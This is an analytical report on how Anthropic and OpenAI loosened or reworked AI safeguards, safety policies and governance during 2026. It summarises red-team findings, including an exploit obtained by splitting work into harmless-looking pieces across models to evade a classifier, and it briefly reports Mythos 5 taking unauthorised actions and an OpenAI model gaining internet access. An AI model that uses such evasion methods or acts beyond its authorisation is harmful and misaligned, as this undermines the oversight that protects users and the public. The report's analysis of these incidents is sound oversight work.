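On 7 August, Anthropic cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. Users could now ask Fable 5 to explain a lab result or help with ordinary clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecule design remained blocked, so the model still could not be used for professional drug development.

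Much of this looks like refinement. A question about cholesterol results wouldn't help someone make a weapon, and the original filter had blocked almost everything so that Anthropic could sell the model for other uses. Anthropic says it would otherwise have had to delay the launch by weeks or months.

Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and that the company also moved the boundary to permit more requests. It had explained in June that a wide safety margin blocks many requests that are probably harmless but also misses fewer harmful ones. Narrowing the margin should therefore let more harmful requests through unless the classifier has improved enough to compensate. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no figure for how often either version missed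 such research.

The model that answered blocked requests had also changed, from Opus 4.8 in June to the newer Opus 5 by August. Anthropic says Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's level of biological ability, but the number of fallbacks does not measure how much help users then got from the fallback model.

### What Fable 5.1 allowed

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. In its announcement, which the trade group NetChoice reposted as *Anthropic Introduces Claude*, the company said that Fable 5.1 took "important steps towards addressing the feedback" from customers on price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, and also cites an 85% cut for biology. The biology figure probably refers to the August improvement, because Anthropic's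 *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says it has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Together with Anthropic's statement, this is direct evidence that customers' complaints influenced which restrictions Anthropic worked on. It doesn't show that the changes made Fable more dangerous.

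Some of the cyber changes clearly made the blocking more precise. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer purely defensive tasks, such as fixing known flaws and responding to attacks. The July list had already classed these tasks as harmless, so blocking them had been a mistake or a precaution.

Anthropic, by contrast, widened what it permits in vulnerability discovery. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, for any user. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which most users receive software. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. That makes sense for a bank's private software, but much of the world's critical software uses open-source programs, whose source code anyone can read.

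Finding vulnerabilities was also most of what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do in June. When the testing company Gray Swan tried an automated attacker on Fable 5.1, the model identified vulnerabilities and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic's policy now permitted both in the public product, less than three months after the government halted Fable 5 over a bypass.

Anthropic's test results help explain why it considered this acceptable. In the first test below, models look for vulnerabilities in open-source software. In the second, they try to write working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic ran the Mythos models with their safeguards off.

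| Model | Released to | Found at least one crash-causing flaw | Wrote a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Vetted partners | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | Public | 61.5% | 8.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Vetted partners; public as Fable 5 | 80.0% | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | Public | 79.4% | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Vetted users; public as Fable 5.1 | 78.7% | 98.0% |

When Fable 5.1 came out, Opus 5 could already find flaws about as often and would search source code for any user, so letting Fable 5.1 do the same may have given attackers little new ability. The results also suggest that Anthropic kept blocking exploits because Mythos 5.1 was far better than Opus 5 at developing them.

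But Opus 5 is Anthropic's own product. On this test, it found flaws slightly more often than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public in April. Within about four months, the company was selling that ability to the public in a cheaper model, which became a reason to allow it in Fable. Equal success rates also don't prove that the models find the same flaws. Mythos 5.1 might find subtler ones that Opus 5 misses, the kind the July list was meant to keep out of Fable's answers.

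Anthropic also widened access by offering all its Enterprise customers Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that direct access to Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted users, at first only certain US organisations. Offering Claude Security is closer to selling the model's outputs than to selling the model, so it gives customers less control than direct access would. But a list of vulnerabilities can still help an attacker who uploads someone else's code.

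### The data-retention rule

With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and not to train models on it. A classifier that examines one conversation at a time may miss an attacker who divides a task into many innocent-looking requests. Stored records let the company notice the pattern afterwards and find false positives.

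The company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, though, its testers obtained one by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and giving some to a less capable model. Anthropic expects weaker models could have achieved much the same unaided. A more capable version of Fable might make the same method more dangerous.

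Many businesses object to a supplier keeping their data, and customers pushed back against the rule, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system meant to give customers the same privacy as if Anthropic stored none of their data, while still letting the company police misuse. It planned to begin offering the system that autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, eWeek reports.

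Of these steps, this interim arrangement looks most like erosion. Anthropic removed a safeguard for some customers before its replacement was ready, and better classifiers cannot fully make up for the lost records, which were meant to catch what classifiers miss. The added danger may still have been small, because established businesses are less likely than anonymous users to be planning an attack, although an employee or someone with a stolen password could misuse their accounts.

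### Version 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the same month it completed its share sale. It cut the price by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through two verification programmes that Anthropic had recently expanded. Fable 5.2 was still the current public version in early December.

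Lower prices attract more use, so more harmful requests may get through even if the filters work as well as before. TechSpot reports that the 5.1 release had already cut the cost of reusing previously processed text, which Anthropic expected to make typical work about 25% cheaper and work by AI agents up to 45% cheaper. A serious attacker would use agents. The larger verification programmes also create more Mythos accounts that someone could steal.

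Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes a news report that 5.2 was Anthropic's first model since a third-party report by the evaluation group METR on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The METR report, which appeared shortly before this release, is useful disclosure, but it concerns a different danger from misuse by customers.

### Measurements that would settle the question

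The 85% and 60% figures measure the drop in how often users are interrupted. They measure almost nothing about missed attacks, because harmful requests are so rare. In the earlier invented example, only 95 of the original classifier's 20,095 blocks stopped harmful requests. An 85% cut would leave about 3,014 blocks, which could include all 95 of those harmful requests or none of them.

The published evidence on misses varies a good deal between the changes:

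| Change | Requests blocked | Evidence on harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| New cyber classifier, 1 July | More harmless coding requests, no figure | Blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases |
| Biology classifier, 7 August | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, no figure |
| Fable 5.1 cyber safeguards, 1 September | Roughly 60% fewer interventions for some users | Top score on a set of harmful requests; about as resistant as Fable 5 to an automated attacker |

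The cyber evidence is fairly good and includes outside testing. Gray Swan's attacker tried to get information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful answers to only two, both dual-use. If Anthropic had simply made the old classifier less sensitive, attackers would probably have done better than before.

A top score is limited evidence, however, because once a classifier catches nearly every example in a test, the test can no longer detect small changes. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% miss rate from a 2% miss rate, Anthropic would need roughly 2,300 separate harmful requests for each version. The score also depends on what counts as harmful. If Anthropic permits a kind of request and drops it from the test, Fable can answer every such request without lowering the score.

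There is much less evidence about the biology safeguards. The system cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each have a section on how well the cyber safeguards resist attack, and the later card adds one on how much they cover, but neither has a matching section for the biology classifier. The August change is therefore the hardest to judge, even though a mistake in biology could do the most harm.

One before-and-after figure did get worse. When Anthropic tested harmful requests without the extra classifiers or its app's standing instructions, Fable 5 gave harmful help in about 3.1% of cases and Fable 5.1 in 5.3%. With the instructions included, both were at about 0.5%. Anthropic says most of the decline since Opus 5, its previous release, came from questions about illegal drugs, which it graded strictly. The result is weak evidence of commercial pressure, since training a new model can change its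 behaviour in unplanned ways. It matters more to businesses that build their own products on Fable, because they write their own instructions.

Four further measurements would do most to separate erosion from refinement:

- The share of harmful requests that each version misses, on a fixed set that includes everything the June version was meant to block.
- The total number of requests, because a lower rate of misses can still mean more harm, as in the worked example on revenue and restrictions.
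- The number of vulnerabilities that Fable 5.1 can find and other public models cannot.
- The number of attacks that Anthropic discovered only because it had stored the data.

Anthropic could publish rates and totals without revealing the dangerous requests. An outside body could keep the test set so that the company couldn't train its classifiers to pass it. Some of the figures would help attackers a little, since they could target the areas with high miss rates. That is a reason to show the weakest results to a regulator first, but not to keep a good result for biology private.

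### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's defence is that it erred on the side of safety. It blocked far too much at first and allowed more only after further work on its classifiers. It told users about the overblocking and announced this plan at the launch, before most customers could complain. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A company that cared only about sales could have launched with a looser filter and waited for problems to appear.

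The filters also hurt Anthropic by keeping professional biologists from using Fable through the summer. Even in September, they blocked more defensive coding than the filters on Opus 5 did. Needless blocks harm other people too. If defenders can't use the best tool to find flaws in their own software, attackers may find those flaws first, and people can die when a medicine is delayed. By this reasoning, Anthropic would have been overcautious if it had never loosened the June filters, and the customers who complained were often right.

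### The case against Anthropic

Critics can accept all of this and still object that Anthropic begins nearly every comparison with Fable 5 in June, when the filters were at or near their strictest. The launch itself was the largest loosening compared with April, when the public had no access to a model of this kind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that the company had at first considered it too dangerous to release.

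Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* (2026), which collects opposing views of news events, gives two versions of the objection. The more cynical one is that Anthropic spent two months warning about Mythos and then sold it "to anyone with a credit card" while it was preparing a share sale and was valued at $965 billion. The other is that no testing programme has reliably predicted how real attackers will behave at scale, so no developer should offer this kind of ability to the public.

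Anthropic's statements give its critics some support. The company writes that it prioritized broad coverage "in order to launch Fable more quickly", so the wish to launch soon shaped the safeguards. TechSpot quotes a representative telling reporters that, of the approaches Anthropic had considered, the filtered release seemed "the best product choice for users". Anthropic released the model while Britain's AI Security Institute was still making progress against the filters. It judged the risk of catastrophe from new biological or chemical weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model. Part of that increase comes from the model's greater ability and would exist even if Anthropic had kept the model in-house, because a state could steal it. Anthropic has not said how much of the increase comes from selling the model.

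Starting with overly strict filters also gives customers lasting influence, because the developer gains goodwill and revenue each time it loosens them. The government pressed for more blocking once in 2026, after a competitor's researchers reported a bypass.

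## Safety commitments and ownership structures under commercial pressure

A developer's written safety policy and ownership structure are supposed to be harder to change than its filters, which it can change in a few weeks. This is meant to stop its leaders from abandoning a precaution as soon as it gets in the way of a sale. OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote theirs in 2025 and 2026, as their product revenue grew.

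### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy required stronger protections if a model became dangerous enough, and sorted them into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

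In the policy, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The promise remained in the policy through version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025.

The early policy had practical effects. To meet its third level, Anthropic developed classifiers that block requests about chemical and biological weapons, at what Anthropic (2026) calls a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the first version.

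On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which no longer contains the general promise to pause.

| | Up to version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic must pause | Anthropic must delay only under conditions that depend on its competitors |
| Protections for the most dangerous models | Anthropic must have them, whatever its rivals do | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry and promises less for itself |
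| Safety goals | Requirements for training and releasing models | A public roadmap of goals, which Anthropic grades itself and may change |
| Reports | The model's abilities and its safeguards | Overall risk, every three to six months |
| Outside review | Expert advice | Published reviews, which are compulsory only in some cases |

Anthropic separated its own promises from its advice to the industry. On new biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to reliably get past a model's safeguards or do catastrophic harm with a stolen copy. Anthropic itself promises only to apply protections at least as strong as its existing third level to a wider range of uses.

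Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, meaning it has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model and no competitor soon will. Version 3.0 defined such a model as one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then have to match their precautions before going ahead.

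If four companies are within months of building a highly capable model and one of them has poor safeguards, neither promise requires Anthropic to delay, because it has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. This may be close to the real situation, since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic itself also decides whether the conditions apply, and admits that it will often lack the information to know whether they do.

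### What Anthropic added

The new roadmap has produced some results. Anthropic planned to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished the system in October 2026, nearly three months early. A simple promise to pause might not have produced this useful work, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success.

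Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each risk report and decide whether to proceed. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company, only if their decision depends heavily on an argument about rivals. One such argument is that Anthropic's model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous.

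Anthropic must obtain outside review when a highly capable model is involved and it has removed important information from the public report. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue. These rules address part of the problem with Gujarat's old pollution audits, but Anthropic still chooses its reviewers, whereas factories in Gujarat's reformed system had no say in who audited them.

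Later versions gave the Trust a larger role. Under version 3.2, from April 2026, it can demand an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.1, published earlier that month, made clear that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December, adds that the company would "strongly consider" a pause even where the policy did not require one. Both pause provisions leave the decision to Anthropic, so they are much weaker than the old promise.

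Version 3.4 also lets Anthropic share its complete risk reports with as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Two hundred is under 4% of the 5,300 employees it had in September. Other cleared staff still get a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing. That is plausible, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice when a report has left something out.

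### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic defends version 3.0 mainly by arguing that if it paused while careless companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The company also said its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the danger was low, but the tests could not establish that the danger was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. The American government had put competitiveness ahead of safety rules, and Anthropic thought it might be impossible for one company to meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation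 RAND that found it was not yet possible to protect a model against the most capable states.

Anthropic could have kept its promise in name by defining the later safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and rewrote the promise openly instead, which was more honest and let outsiders see what had changed.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the change to upset people. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could still easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself.

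Whether this counts as breaking a promise depends on what people reasonably relied on. Anthropic followed the formal procedure for changing the policy. But a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because keeping it looked likely to become expensive. Staff or donors who had trusted the company because of that promise had a fair complaint, even if they had overlooked the warning.

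The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the race they now use as an excuse. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports his argument that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This criticism fits the industry better than it fits Anthropic alone, which had supported some regulation. It also applies less well to 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed binding rules.

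### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic changed two important risk thresholds after February. On 26 May, two weeks before Fable 5 went on sale, it rewrote the one for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had applied to a model that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a team with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now applies to a model that can replace the rare experts needed to develop weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

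A model can help experts long before it can replace them, so changing the threshold from helping to replacing made it harder to reach, while lowering the required level of damage made it easier. Outsiders cannot tell which change mattered more for Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged to be below the new threshold. The timing looks suspicious, but reaching the threshold would not have stopped the release. Anthropic would have had to extend its protections to more uses, and Fable 5 already blocked most biology requests.

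The other threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. By July, Anthropic required signs that AI was doubling the overall rate of progress for the threshold to apply. This is a demanding test because progress compounds. If models normally become nine times more advanced in a year by some measure, doubling the rate would fit two years of growth into one and make them 81 times more advanced. Under version 3.4, the threshold also does not apply if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes.

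The July change narrowed the threshold, but four months later Anthropic declared that it had met the new one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company based this decision on its rate of progress and the future models it expected. This is compatible with its judgment a day earlier, when it released Mythos 5.2 and concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model had not reached the threshold by itself. Anthropic announced the finding during a share sale, which suggests that it was not only trying to avoid awkward findings, though it also had a legal duty not to mislead investors.

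Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to have adequate protections ready at that point or pause. Under version 3.4, the decision made outside review more likely and the competitor conditions relevant, but it did not automatically stop anything.

### OpenAI's move from charity to company

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, before it had much to sell, and kept it under the control of the original non-profit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and any profit above that limit would go to the non-profit. The limit was so high that it did little to reduce investors' interest in ordinary commercial success, but it would have given the non-profit most of the gains if OpenAI had become extraordinarily profitable.

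OpenAI's non-profit board owed its duty to the mission and could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was returning to the job and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The reasons for the dismissal remain disputed, so it is not a clear case of a board trying to stop a dangerous product. But the episode showed how hard it can be to use a legal power against the people a company depends on. Many of the employees who threatened to leave owned a stake in OpenAI and were expecting a chance to sell some of it.

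In late 2024 OpenAI planned to take control away from the non-profit. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. In October OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and removed the limits on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

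The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general and must notify them of major changes to its governance. The attorneys general could go to court if OpenAI broke the agreement, but they do not approve individual models.

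The Foundation has unusually strong formal power over releases. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board, and its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion. Halting an important product could therefore cost the Foundation billions of dollars. The Foundation is not publicly known to have halted a release.

OpenAI also changed the mission statement in its tax filings. The older version included the goal of AI that "safely benefits humanity" and freedom from the need to make a financial return. The filing for 2024 dropped both and gave the aim as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Critics noticed that "safely" was missing, but OpenAI's charter had used almost the same shorter wording since 2018. The edit is weak evidence of a change in behaviour, and the agreement with the attorneys general matters much more.

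### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0, OpenAI added a clause that allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules.

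The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as other companies become more careless. In a hypothetical example, a rival raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 3%, and OpenAI then loosens its safeguards, adding 0.2 percentage points. That increase is small next to 3%, but it is a fifth of the original 1%. If five companies each add 0.2 points by the same reasoning, together they add a full percentage point.

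Like Anthropic's rule on vulnerabilities that other models can easily find, the clause makes sense when attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The case for the clause is weaker when OpenAI's model is better, since attackers may still prefer it.

### What a public benefit corporation can do

The law does not specify how heavily a public benefit corporation's directors must weigh its public purpose against shareholders' interests. If investors object to delaying a dangerous product, directors can cite the public purpose, but directors who release the product can also say that they weighed that purpose and found the benefits greater. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests, so members of the public cannot.

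The legal form therefore allows restraint more than it requires it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty might lead some investors to pay less for Anthropic's shares. If they did, the legal form would cost the company even in years when its directors never used it.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people without a financial stake some control over the company. Its trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and choose their own successors. In October 2026 the trustees were the global health expert Neil Shah, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat vacant.

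The Trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, who can then overrule or replace the chief executive. It does not normally decide on products. Anthropic's share prospectus and 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of the same arrangements, describe several limits on the Trust's power to elect and remove directors.

| Group | Main powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
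| The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | For one of the four, others can contest its choice |
| The seven founders | Hold 50.1% of the vote on general matters, enough to elect the other three directors | If they cannot reach a majority among themselves, their votes follow those of ordinary shareholders |
| The board's nominating committee | Can refuse the Trust's choice for one designated seat, or its removal of that director without a stated fault | Employees then decide |
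| Employees | Vote on that dispute and a few other matters | Their special shares carry no general vote |
| Ordinary shareholders | Vote on general matters | The founders can outvote them |

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay. He also thinks the trustees are better suited to corporate governance than to judging AI safety. Anthropic could reply that the trustees can call on technical reviewers, and that people who have led large institutions may be better at saying no.

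One argument for giving employees the deciding vote is that many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its safety mission, and they know more about its models than outsiders do. But many of them also own shares, as did the OpenAI staff who helped to restore Altman. In a dispute about stopping a profitable product, these employees would have a conflict of interest that the trustees would not.

The Trust has also been slow to use its powers. Anthropic had planned for it to choose three of five directors by November 2024, but after that date the company's website still listed only four directors. In October 2026, one of the four board seats the Trust fills was empty, so its appointees made up only half of the six sitting directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the chief executive could break a tie under the rules in force before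 the share sale. The post also notes that the agreement governing the Trust is not public, so outsiders do not know exactly how shareholders might dissolve it.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Trust can stop company decisions. There is no public record that the Trust has ever stopped a release, or that the public benefit duty has forced anyone to stop one. The known restrictions on Anthropic's models in 2026 came from its managers or from the government. The Trust could have influenced some of these decisions in private, or managers might have been more careful because it could object, but outsiders would not be able to see either effect.

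Some of Anthropic's suppliers now also have a financial interest in its growth. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment to Anthropic and offers to help finance it, bought about $1 billion of shares in November. Google bought about $10 billion. Business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, but a company that depends on them for computing power may still listen to them.

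### The dispute over military use

Anthropic's clearest refusal of a powerful customer was over limits on military use, which were separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In July 2025 the company won a US Department of Defense contract worth up to $200 million. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic kept two limits on military work, barring the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons.

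In February 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused the same week it published version 3.0. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to other military contractors. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

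Losing the contract would not have hurt Anthropic much, since even the full $200 million is just over 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The label was a more serious threat because large companies that work for the military might have had to stop using Claude. Anthropic held to its limits anyway, which is good evidence that it does not always give in to financial or government pressure.

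The refusal also had commercial benefits. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days, according to Atlas Daily's summary of an Axios report. Giving in might have driven away staff. A company can more easily keep a restriction that customers and employees see and admire than one that only makes its product refuse more requests.

### Pauses in training and release

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their most advanced work during 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. From 20 September to 1 October, it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

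Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the models were running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security conditions before returning to its usual work.

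These pauses took up expensive time and staff, but customers could still buy the existing models, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in the week it disclosed its training pause. The incidents were also easy to trace to the companies responsible, which would have had to answer for any further damage. The pauses therefore show that developers will stop to fix a visible failure of their own. They are weaker evidence that developers would stop over misuse by customers, which a company may never discover.

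The pause Anthropic announced on 30 November dealt more directly with misuse. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that the pause will last until Anthropic improves its classifiers for misuse. The company also delayed the main training of its next model from November to at least January. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to make future models more capable. Amodei described these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and said that no incident had caused the training delay.

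Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in the lead, according to Quartz (2026). It had said that any credible slowdown needed several developers in several countries to stop together and check on one another. The November steps went slightly further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate their effects. The delay in training would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic applied it to every advance, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

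Such forecasts are very uncertain, but they help distinguish the losses from a pause from its benefits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) also considers the 14-day wait badly inadequate. He compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car.

Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the news, at $98.85. Many things can move a share price on one day, and investors may have welcomed the prospect of rules for Anthropic's rivals. Still, the rise suggests that shareholders don't punish every sign of caution.

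### Amodei's proposal for binding law

The same announcement contained a plan for federal legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes that the leading developers assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. They would also have to undergo outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the release or even the training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve that model's successors.

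*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two further parts of the plan, which would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they obeyed the federal law. Both provisions make it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to get weak national rules that would protect Anthropic from stronger ones.

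Amodei has acknowledged accusations that Anthropic seeks "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help it and burden its competitors. Anthropic would benefit from a law that imposed its own safety costs on rivals, much as DNA companies that already screen their orders would benefit from compulsory screening. But the waiting period would probably slow the leading company most, since followers could use the time to catch up. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this fails. A long wait would directly hinder that plan.

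The law would also restore a requirement that Anthropic removed in version 3.0, to stop when the protections are not good enough. Unlike Anthropic's own rule, it would bind competitors too. Lifland supports much of the plan but wants a longer wait and a pause in AI research as soon as possible, while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first.

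### Revenue, competition, politics or learning

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. To understand why the company weakened its promise to pause, it helps to ask what we would expect to see under each possible explanation, because a list of good and bad decisions will not reveal the cause.

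If a shortage of money were the cause, Anthropic should have loosened its rules when it was short of cash and tightened them when it was rich. But it dropped the promise in February, less than two weeks after announcing a $30 billion investment, when it had no urgent need for revenue. The November pause does fit the prediction, since Anthropic announced it ten days after a share sale that left it with about $117 billion. Expected revenue may matter more than cash, because investors had paid for future growth and Anthropic was signing computing contracts that only growth could cover.

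Competition explains the wording of version 3.0 better, since its remaining promises to delay depend on rivals. Other developers made similar changes. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Earlier that year, Google DeepMind described some protections in its safety framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its adoption of the framework might depend on what other organisations did. Google's advertising business could pay for DeepMind's work without any AI sales, so dependence on product revenue is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

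Competition and revenue are hard to separate completely, because a company that loses the lead also loses customers. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. A company might fear falling behind because it would lose sales, influence over safety, or both. Anthropic cites influence, but that influence depends on frontier models, which it pays for with sales and investment.

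Government pressure probably played a smaller part. Anthropic cited an anti-regulatory political climate, but it was willing to defy the government in the military dispute that same week. The government's most forceful action against its public models, the June export-control order, pushed the company toward more protection.

Anthropic's account of what it learned is credible on one point, which is that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. That is a good reason to change how it measures danger, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, because Anthropic could have kept treating doubtful cases as dangerous, as it had until then. A company that learns honestly from experience should also tighten some of its rules. The Trust's added powers and the November declaration on AI research are examples of such tightening, but neither replaced the requirement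 to stop.

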